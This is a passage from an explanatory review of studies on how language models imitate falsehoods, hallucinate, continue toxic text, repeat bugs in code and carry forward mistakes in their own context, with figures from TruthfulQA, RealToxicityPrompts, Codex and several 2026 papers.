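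*Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) provides better evidence because nobody had filtered the questions against the models it tested. It used the multiple-choice versions of the questions to test eight base models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during pretraining. Larger models scored lower, and scores also fell as models trained on more text, with faster declines in larger models. A model's design and size stay constant during training, so this is close to a direct test of the idea that learning the text better means repeating its errors more. Pythia and GPT-Neo/J were both trained on the Pile, so their agreement is weaker evidence about models trained on other collections.

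Inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse, can reverse on some tasks as models grow further. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion weights, on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that show inverse scaling. Average performance on ten of these tasks fell with size and then rose again. However, *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones on three of the tasks. One was Memo Trap, in which the model has to end a famous quotation with an unusual word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

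Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, cite the PaLM result as evidence that truthfulness recovers with scale, but that result came from the prize tasks, which did not include TruthfulQA. Wei and colleagues' explanation of the result doesn't easily apply to TruthfulQA either. They think medium-sized models perform an easier task that distracts from the real one, and that only large models avoid the distraction. But a base model is trained to predict text, and repeating a popular myth may be the best way to do that.

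Other groups soon tested newer models on TruthfulQA, and Lin and colleagues added the results to their paper. In three model families, multiple-choice scores began to rise with size again among the largest models. One family was InstructGPT, the post-trained version of GPT-3. Another came from Anthropic, which had trained its models to behave as though a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. Without this training, the Anthropic models showed the same decline as GPT-3, which is good evidence that post-training can reverse the trend.

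The third family was DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion weights. Its developers had filtered the pretraining text more heavily for quality, so cleaner text may also help, though Gopher differed from GPT-3 in other ways. Scores rose slowly with size. A straight line through InstructGPT's scores reaches only 48 percent at 10²⁰ weights, while the human scored 95 percent on this version. Lin and colleagues warn that three data points are too few to trust such a line. On written answers, the best of the newer models was WebGPT, a post-trained model with a search engine and a web browser, but it still scored well below the human.

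### Truthful and untruthful agents

The training text contains corrections as well as myths, and a model might learn which writers tend to be right. Joshi and colleagues propose that accurate writers share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model groups these writers into a truthful persona. The model could then apply the persona to subjects where it has seen little from a particular writer.

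The first test used Alpaca, a post-trained model. After further training on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions, its share of true answers on 164 other questions rose from 32 to 58 percent, according to human graders. Training on false answers lowered it to 7 percent. The training and test questions had no facts in common, so something more general must have changed. The change may have been fairly shallow, because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right reply. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

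To control the training text, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on arithmetic equations, each labelled with the agent that had supposedly written it. Every operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. An agent that was truthful about an operator used the true meaning at least 80 percent of the time, and an untruthful one used it at most 20 percent of the time.

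In one version of the training text, agents A and B were truthful about all four operators and agent C about none. In the other version, each of the three was truthful about two operators, with little overlap. This version still contained true answers for every operator, but no group of agents was reliably truthful. Both versions also included agents D to G, which used only the first three operators. Of these, G was the most truthful and D the least. The experiment tested what the network would predict when G or D used the fourth operator.

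When the training text included a truthful group, the network produced mostly true answers for G on the fourth operator and mostly false ones for D. Without such a group, its answers showed no clear pattern. It even tended to produce false answers for G, because the agent most similar to G on the other operators was wrong about the fourth.

Joshi and colleagues then trained linear probes on the network whose training data included a truthful group. The probes could recover both the true and the false result just before the network answered, whichever agent was writing. Their accuracy ranged from 79 to 100 percent, compared with less than 50 percent for the result of an unrelated operation. This suggests that the network computes both answers and then selects the one that fits the agent. If large models work similarly, this would help explain why modest further training can make them more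 truthful, since the training would only have to change which answer the model selects.

The experiment shows that a network can carry an agent's truthfulness over to a new subject, but only if there is a consistent group of agents. It doesn't show that the network can recognise truth. The researchers chose the true meanings at random, so a network trained on the same equations with the labels "true" and "false" swapped would behave identically. The network could learn only which agents agree with each other. In real text, authors are seldom labelled so neatly, accurate writers disagree about some things, and a myth may be easier to learn than the truth.

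### Why error-free text still leads to errors

A network can learn correct training text well, but that text may not contain the fact in question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model will still make errors under these conditions.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model may have learned that a date follows "was born on", but it has no evidence for any particular date. If no date is more likely than another, its best prediction gives equal probability to all 365 days, and a date sampled from that distribution is wrong 364 times out of 365. The model could avoid the error by writing "I don't know", but if people rarely write that after "was born on", a model that often did so would predict the text less well.

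The general proof treats the language model as a classifier that sorts valid statements from plausible errors. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| as their sizes. The test material is half valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training distribution, and half errors picked at random from E. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

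err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_class is the share of the test material that the classifier gets wrong. A model that rarely generated errors would have to give them very low probabilities, so its probabilities could be used to tell valid statements from errors. If the training text gives no basis for telling them apart, as with a birthday it never mentions, the model has to generate errors.

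The other two terms are usually small. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements the classifier accepts and the total that the training distribution gives to them. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions. Measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The base model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and the post-trained model's probabilities matched less well.

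Kalai and colleagues also estimate how common such errors should be, using a method from Alan Turing. The share of examples in a sample that occur only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be new. So if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a margin for limited data, so with perfect calibration the guaranteed minimum in this example is about 18 percent for 100 million training examples and 8 percent for one million.

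The model can produce a wrong date that nobody has written, imitating only the form of the answer, so these errors are not imitative falsehoods. The two kinds of error also tend to look different when an experimenter repeats a question. DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at Kalai's birthday, although the prompt included an instruction to answer only if it knew. GPT-3 gave three seconds as a goldfish's memory span under two different wordings of the question. A larger network won't help with the birthday unless the training text contains the date or some evidence for it.

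Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are unavoidable only for base models. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never invent a birthday, but it would be very bad at predicting text. Post-training can make a model more likely to admit ignorance, and it does make models repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories less often. But most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues argue that this encourages developers to train models that guess.

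An invented birthday also complicates the view that a model only reproduces what its prompt elicits. The prompt elicits a date, but neither the prompt nor the training text contains the date the model writes.

### When all the text shares an error

A network can learn to follow accurate writers only if its training text includes some. Before the discovery of the neutron in 1932, physicists generally thought that atomic nuclei consisted of protons and electrons. If a model were trained only on earlier text, a prompt such as the one about Professor Smith could not lead it to write like a better-informed author, because the text would contain none.

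Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model that could be used to test this. The base version of talkie has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Talkie also has a post-trained chat version and a "modern twin" of the base model, which has the same design but was trained on recent web text. Levine and colleagues note that talkie reflects the "culture and values" of its sources, but they report no answers in which it repeats a scientific error of the period.

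The published sample answers are mostly about the future. In The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie predicts that a second world war is unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though the answer includes a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe. It also predicts that steamships will link London and New York in ten days in 2026. These answers, which appear to come from the chat version, are poor evidence about imitative falsehoods because a wrong forecast is not a false belief about an established fact. The steamship answer also doesn't match what informed people knew in 1930, when the fastest liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days.

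A proper test would have to deal with leakage, where later information enters the training text through misdated documents or modern footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had picked up some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. If it gave a correct account of the nucleus, the answer might have leaked in the same way.

A wrong account from talkie might only mean that the model learned poorly. Most of its training text came from imperfect machine transcriptions of old pages, and it scored below its modern counterpart on knowledge tests. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 closed only about half of the gap.

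In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested talkie on historical events, requiring the correct year and some correct detail. The base version answered correctly for 2.9 percent of events before its cutoff, and the chat version for 34.5 percent. Neither answered correctly for any later event, so leakage of later information seems rare, at least for events of this kind. The base version's low score makes its wrong answers hard to interpret. The chat version does better, but its training used feedback from Claude, a modern model, which may have affected its answers.

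Comparing probabilities would avoid some of these difficulties. An experimenter could give both base models the words "An atomic nucleus consists of protons and", inside many documents, and compare the probabilities of "electrons" and "neutrons". A capable enough model might work out from other evidence in its training text that the accepted view was wrong. Levine and colleagues similarly ask whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. But if talkie preferred "electrons" in every document, including those by the most careful experts, the error would be both pure imitation and a very stable default tendency.

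## How models continue toxic text

Abuse is rare in most collections of text. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, estimated that about 4 percent of the documents in GPT-2's training text are toxic, roughly meaning rude or hateful enough to drive people out of a discussion. A base model that only mirrors its prompt should write abuse only after abuse, while one that also reproduces its training text should occasionally write it after a harmless prompt or no prompt.

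### Measuring toxicity

Gehman and colleagues took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each one from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Toxic sentences are rare, so they selected 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, about 100,000 in total. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. A prompt counted as toxic if it scored at least 0.5 on its own, and as harmless otherwise.

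Each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, and Perspective scored each one for toxicity. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more.

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or above? |
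|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.03, 0.20, 0.11, 0.06 | 0.20 | No |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.20) / 2, or 0.41, and the toxicity probability is 50 percent. But only one continuation in eight is toxic, so the toxic fraction, another common measure, is 12.5 percent.

The first two figures rise with the number of continuations. If each continuation independently has a probability q of being toxic, the probability that at least one of k continuations is toxic is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With 25 continuations, a q of 2.6 percent gives a toxicity probability of 48 percent.

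### Toxic output without a toxic prompt

The 2020 study tested only base models: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of CTRL, which takes a code for the kind of text to write. Their toxicity probabilities were 82 to 90 percent for toxic prompts and 44 to 60 percent for harmless ones. GPT-2's probability for harmless prompts was 48 percent, so on average at least 2.6 percent of those continuations were toxic.

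But many of the harmless prompts may have contained cues that the original sentence was toxic. Half the original sentences were toxic as a whole, but only about 22,000 prompts were. More than a third of the harmless prompts must therefore be the first halves of toxic sentences, and a model that inferred from one of them that the writer was angry would often have been right. The prompts that led all five models to write highly toxic text tended to be toxic themselves, or to contain an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

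Gehman and colleagues also ran the models with no prompt except a marker for the start of a text. GPT-2 had a 33 percent chance of producing at least one toxic output in 25 tries, or about 1.6 percent per output. This is better evidence against the view that models only mirror their prompts, because the prompt had no content to mirror. The rate is low and roughly matches the share of toxic text in GPT-2's training data, although short outputs and whole documents are not strictly comparable.

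To test the influence of training text, the researchers continued GPT-2's pretraining on either toxic or non-toxic documents and measured the toxicity probability again.

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Further pretraining on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Further pretraining on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

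Further training on toxic text made the model's output more toxic under all three conditions. After this training, the model produced toxic text less often with harmless prompts than with no prompt. In dispositional terms, the harmless prompts partly masked a tendency that the training had strengthened.

It is harder to say whether models follow a prompt's tone more closely than people do. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a Google model, found that the toxicity of continuations closely followed that of the prompts, and took this as a sign that prompts influence models too strongly. In the human-written sentences, the toxicity of the two halves was slightly negatively correlated (r = −0.08). But the choice of sentences lowers this correlation, because a toxic sentence with a harmless first half usually has a toxic second half, so the correlation doesn't show how people generally continue harmless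 text.

### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions in 2026

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested newer models on prompts from DecodingTrust, which has one set meant to elicit toxic text and one meant not to. They compared two of the base models with versions post-trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Kind | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
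|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Post-trained | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Post-trained | 4.7% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 7B | Base | 20.9% | 98.4% |
| Bloom 7B | Base | 10.3% | 95.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call these figures toxicity probabilities but describe them as average scores. They can't be average scores for the toxic prompts, because the base version of Llama has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84 on those prompts, and its average score can't be higher than its average maximum. The figures are more likely the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The prompts also differ from those of 2020, so it would not be fair to compare these figures with GPT-3's.

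In the table, post-training had much more effect on harmless prompts than on toxic ones. It cut Llama's rate of toxic continuations by seven eighths for harmless prompts, compared with only about a third for toxic ones. In one example, a model completed an unfinished insult and then added, "I can't engage with that kind of language." *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, gave toxic responses to between 34 and 40 percent of prompts. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups that mostly avoid slurs.

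*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) replicated the 2020 study on the smallest GPT-2 and found that only 4.2 percent of continuations scored 0.5 or more. It used a mostly harmless subset of the same prompts and sampled one continuation for each instead of 25. If every prompt had a 4.2 percent risk per continuation, 25 tries would give a toxicity probability of 66 percent, higher than the original 48 percent. The two results are compatible if some prompts have much more risk than others. Changes to Perspective between the two studies may also have affected the figures.

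Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, argue that toxic continuations of harmless prompts come from associations inside the model. They looked for directions in the final layer's activations that make toxic words more probable, and removed part of the activation along those directions as the model ran. Average toxicity fell by 38 percent in the base version of Mistral-7B and by 34 percent in a version trained further on examples. The directions therefore help cause toxic words. This doesn't rule out an explanation based on the prompt, because a model might use the same directions after inferring from subtle cues that the writer is abusive.

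### How far to trust the scores

All these rates depend on an automatic classifier. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective with their own judgments and found 88 percent agreement on web documents but only 80 percent on GPT-2's output. Even a small error rate matters when toxic output is rare. If a classifier wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless continuations, a model that never wrote anything toxic would have a measured toxicity probability of 40 percent over 25 tries.

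The low rate after further pretraining on non-toxic text, 9 percent with no prompt, suggests that errors were less common than this. That rate corresponds to about 0.4 percent of single outputs, including any false alarms. But the researchers had used Perspective to select the non-toxic training text, so the training may also have stopped the model from producing the kind of harmless text that Perspective wrongly flags.

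Perspective scores a passage without information about who is speaking or to whom. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026), a review of 241 papers, reports that Perspective flags too much African-American English and too many reclaimed slurs, while missing hateful text that takes background knowledge to recognise. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. One insult scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the passages on the web with that score are toxic.

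Jigsaw has also retrained the classifier, sometimes without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same 2020 prompts and found that the number classified as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. When they rescored the outputs of 37 models in a public benchmark, one model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across years, since the same version of the classifier usually scores every model.

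Even within one study, a method for reducing toxicity may mainly lower the toxicity score rather than the toxicity itself. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that after models were detoxified, human ratings of high-scoring continuations differed substantially from Perspective's. The GPT-2 replication also tested DExperts, which adjusts each token's probability using one model trained on toxic comments and another trained on non-toxic ones. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2 percent to zero, but the training comments came from a Jigsaw dataset, so the method and the test were not independent.

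Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but nobody will be able to use it to score new output after that date. Singh and colleagues used Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, which was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's concept of toxicity.

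### Recognising toxic text without writing it

A model needs some knowledge of abuse to recognise it, and most ways of teaching this also train the model to write abuse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small base model, on cleaned web text with varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. With 10 percent 4chan text, average toxicity on the 2020 prompts rose from 31 to 46 on a scale of 100. Linear probes detected toxicity slightly better in a version with 25 percent 4chan text than in the cleanest version.

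The version with 10 percent 4chan text was also easier to make polite. An instruction to be respectful lowered its score from 46 to 25 but left the clean version's score at 31. After post-training on an AI model's preferences, the 4chan version scored 13 and the clean version scored 30. How much abuse a model writes by default is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will write after an instruction or further training.

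Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to pretrain models to understand toxic text without learning to generate it. Ordinary training lowers a loss of −log p for every token, where p is the probability the model assigned to it. Their method, SLUNG, changes the loss only for tokens in toxic passages. One version sets it to zero. The other uses −log(1 − p), which penalises the model for assigning those tokens a high probability. If p is 0.9, the ordinary loss is about 0.1 and the penalty is about 2.3.

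The toxic tokens remain in the context in both versions. If an insult comes before the reply "That was cruel", the model can predict the reply better by using the insult, so training still rewards it for representing the insult.

Wang and colleagues took OLMo 1B near the end of its pretraining and continued training it for 4 billion tokens. About 5 percent of these came from Reddit documents that OLMo's toxicity filter had rejected. For comparison, they trained one model on the same documents in the ordinary way and another on only the non-toxic sentences, and they kept the original OLMo, which had seen none of the documents. They measured the toxicity of each model's continuations and trained linear probes to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones.

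Ordinary training on the documents made the model's output much more toxic. The original OLMo produced the least toxic text but had the worst probe results, and adding only the non-toxic sentences did not improve them. Both versions of SLUNG led to better probe results and much less toxic output than ordinary training. This advantage remained after instruction tuning.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested knowledge through the model's answers instead of probes. They trained OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the tokens to avoid.

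| Training | Answers that contain a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| SLUNG, zero loss | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| SLUNG, penalty | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model mostly copied names from the questions. The SLUNG models often wrote "he" or "she" instead, even when training had not penalised the names. They were somewhat less accurate than models given ordinary training but far more accurate than the untrained model.

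Together, the experiments are good evidence that a small model can learn about a kind of text without becoming much more likely to write it, but they don't show that the model is unable to write it. In the toxicity test, the model always chose the most probable next token, so the test could easily miss abuse that appears in 2 percent of random samples. Keeping toxic text out of pretraining altogether may not remove the ability either. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering durably kept knowledge about biological threats out of a model, but that filtering for toxicity did not give lasting protection against toxic output. This is likely because writing an insult takes little specialist knowledge, and a model learns most of the necessary words from ordinary text.

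## How mistakes in the prompt lead to more mistakes

Code is easier to judge than abusive text because a program can run a function on test inputs and check the results, without relying on a classifier like Perspective. If a model writes correct functions after one prompt and faulty ones after another, the faulty ones don't show that it can't write correct ones.

### The Codex experiment

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, a family of OpenAI models whose descendants powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. They trained GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub. This training was still next-token prediction, so Codex is a specialised base model.

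For 30 programming problems, the researchers wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors, that let a function run but return wrong answers. They then tested Codex on 158 problems. Each prompt contained three solved examples with correct code, three with bugs, or no examples, followed by a description of the function to write. The examples were separate functions, so nothing in them prevented Codex from writing the new one correctly.

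Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding a comment with the instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped only a little. Even with no examples, Codex did significantly worse than after correct ones. One would expect this if a model with no evidence about the author imitates the usual mix of careful and careless programmers, though correct examples may also help in other ways.

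Chen and colleagues argue that this is misalignment rather than incompetence. By their definition, a model is misaligned if it produces output B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell when the user wants it. A model counts as having an ability if prompting or light training can bring it out. Codex's results after correct examples are good evidence that it could write better code. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because the researchers assumed they could easily train Codex to detect the instruction.

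Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the experiment in his *Alignment Newsletter*, suggested that the gap grows because larger models are better at picking up the correlation between earlier bugs and later ones. He compared Codex to a system that would "know" how to do a task but not be "motivated" to do it. A reader objected that Codex is more like a simulator, which is supposed to continue buggy code with buggy code. Shah replied that he meant only that Codex lacks a motive to help, not that it has some other motive, and that he cares whether a model solves his problem. The two agreed about what Codex does. In dispositional terms, the buggy examples mask its tendency to write correct code.

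Another possible explanation is that the buggy examples were so unusual that Codex could no longer write good code after them. Chen and colleagues think this played little part, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs.

### A bug in the unfinished function

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put bugs in the function the model had to finish, rather than in other functions as in the Codex experiment. They took correct solutions, changed one operator to its opposite, such as plus to minus, and cut the code off somewhere after the change. They tested two families of base models, CodeGen and InCoder, on 1,896 of these unfinished functions. The table shows how often a single attempt passed all the tests.

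| Model | Correct opening | Opening with a bug | No opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million weights | 43.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |

Models did worse with a buggy opening than with no opening. Most of this effect has a different cause from the Codex result, although it looks like a much stronger version of it. For example, one function should add up deposits and withdrawals and report whether the balance ever falls below zero, but the bug makes it subtract each amount instead. If the model then writes the usual next lines, which check for a negative balance, the function fails even though those lines contain no mistake.

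Dinh and colleagues inspected the larger CodeGen model's failures by hand and found that in 90 percent of instances it wrote its usual completion, as if the bug were not there. They had kept only bugs that made the original ending fail, so a model that ignored the bug and wrote that ending would score zero. The low scores are therefore mainly evidence that the models failed to adapt to bugs, and only weak evidence that they imitate them.

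The models' probabilities may still indicate where the bug is. In one attempted fix, the researchers found the token whose probability was furthest below that of the most likely alternative, and had a model rewrite the line containing it before completing the function. This raised the larger CodeGen model's success rate from 3.1 to 24.9 percent. With more realistic bugs, taken from rejected programming contest entries, the rate rose only from 4.3 to 7.2 percent.

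### Errors in long tasks

Many of the mistakes in a model's context are its own. Sinha, Arun and colleagues studied this with a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user gives one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. The main tests used post-trained models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

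If a model has a constant probability p of getting each step right, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is pᵗ. At p = 0.99, that chance drops to half after about 69 steps. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below half within 15 steps. Accuracy on individual steps also declined as the task went on.

This decline could come from the length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't by itself make later steps count as wrong.

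Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models. Three post-trained models with over 200 billion weights, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also did worse as the researchers added errors.

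Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training by reward may have made these models less prone to produce the most likely continuation. The context also left out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have treated each turn separately. Their written reasoning did not refer to their previous answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on older turns.

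The researchers looked for a similar effect in more realistic tasks by reading other people's notes on failed runs by AI agents. They judged that about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33 percent on a simulated shopping site and 48 percent on a set of household tasks. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which step in a run was the mistake.

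### Wrong drafts

Reasoning before answering gives less protection when the task requires the model to examine the earlier attempt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven post-trained reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before writing a new solution. They used problems that the strongest openly available models solved only some of the time. One of the eight tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four whole numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models on 653 of these puzzles.

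| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3% | 56.9% | 57.1% |
| Nemotron-32B | 79.5% | 56.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3% | 41.6% | 39.3% |

Accuracy fell much less for the strongest models. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro only on competition mathematics. With one wrong draft, GPT-5's accuracy on the four problem sets ranged from 6 points lower to 1 point higher, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by at most 4 points. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so small differences mean little.

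The Game of 24 also lets researchers measure how closely a new answer resembles the draft. An expression such as (8 − 4) × (7 − 1) forms a tree, with the multiplication at the top and a subtraction on each branch. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the fewest changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Answers written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers written without it. The models therefore reused parts of the draft's structure as well as making more mistakes.

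Accuracy still dropped substantially on most tasks when Cheng and colleagues told the models that the draft was wrong. They also looked separately at cases where a model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. The Nemotron models partly recovered in these cases and sometimes did better than without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B did not recover. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, it scored 52 percent without a draft, 17.5 percent with a wrong one, and 28.5 percent where it had identified the draft as wrong. Selecting those cases should, if anything, raise the model's score, so this is good evidence that recognising an error does not always undo its effect.

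This is a problem for systems that repeatedly ask a model to improve its own work. When GPT-OSS-20B revised its answers over several rounds, its accuracy gradually declined, whereas a majority vote among independent attempts steadily improved it. Cheng and colleagues then trained the model to start over after finding an error. On the 2024 problems, its score after one wrong draft rose from 17.5 to 40.6 percent, but it became worse at using correct drafts.

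### Repeating the same wrong answer

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often models repeat a particular mistake. They tested seven post-trained models with 2 to 9 billion weights on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions with four options each. In one version of the prompt, the assistant had given a randomly chosen wrong answer to the question in earlier turns. In another, the user suggested the wrong answer.

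About a third of a model's wrong answers would match the earlier answer by chance. Across the seven models, the match rate ranged from 45 to 87 percent after two earlier turns and from 75 to 99 percent after ten. Nam and colleagues summarise their result as "above 75%", but this holds for all seven models only after ten turns. When the user suggested the answer once, the rate ranged from 35 percent, hardly above chance, to 89 percent.

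The answers also became more consistent. The researchers asked the same question 50 times and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 bits if a model always picks the same option and 2 bits if it picks all four equally often. For Llama-3.2-3B, average entropy fell from 1.30 bits with no earlier answers in the prompt to 0.15 bits after ten wrong answers.

Mistakes in the prompt also make larger post-trained models less accurate. On questions about geometric shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37 percent after wrong answers from the assistant and 39 percent after a wrong suggestion from the user.

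A model may also copy an answer that is correct. In a small test with five programming problems, Nam and colleagues gave the models a working but unusual solution, such as one that listed every possible input with its answer. After five turns containing such a solution, Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program in all 50 attempts on three of the problems. Without the earlier turns, it wrote 3 to 27 different programs for each.

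### Attention heads that copy false labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) examined the internals of language models to find out how false examples in a prompt change the answer. They tested eight base models and three instruction-tuned ones on 14 text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples. In the main condition, every label was wrong in a consistent way. If the classes were animal, plant and sport, for instance, every plant might be labelled "sport" and every animal "plant".

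False labels reduced accuracy, and for most tasks the harm grew with the number of examples. With 40 examples, the base model GPT-J was 28 points less accurate with consistently false labels than with correct ones, and 15 points less accurate with random labels. On tasks with more than two classes, GPT-J chose the wrong label that followed the false pattern about twice as often after 40 examples as it did with none, so its errors were not just random guesses.

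To see when the false answer appears, Halawi and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. A transformer's final step converts the last layer's activations into scores for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this final step to an earlier layer:

scores at layer ℓ = W × LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, LayerNorm rescales it, and W is the matrix the model normally applies after its last layer. The result is roughly the answer the model would give if it stopped at layer ℓ. Unlike a linear probe, this method needs no additional training.

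In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the labels were true or false. Accuracy with true and false labels then diverged sharply at a "critical layer". In GPT-J, this came between layers 13 and 14, about halfway through the network, on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy kept improving with true labels and declined with false ones. On all but one dataset, stopping after layer 16 gave better answers to prompts with false labels than running the whole network.

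The researchers next removed different parts of GPT-J's later layers. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, giving some tokens more weight than others. Feed-forward blocks process each position separately. The table shows average accuracy over the 14 tasks.

| Version of GPT-J | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| No late attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
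| No late feed-forward blocks | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Neither | 47.7% | 64.0% |

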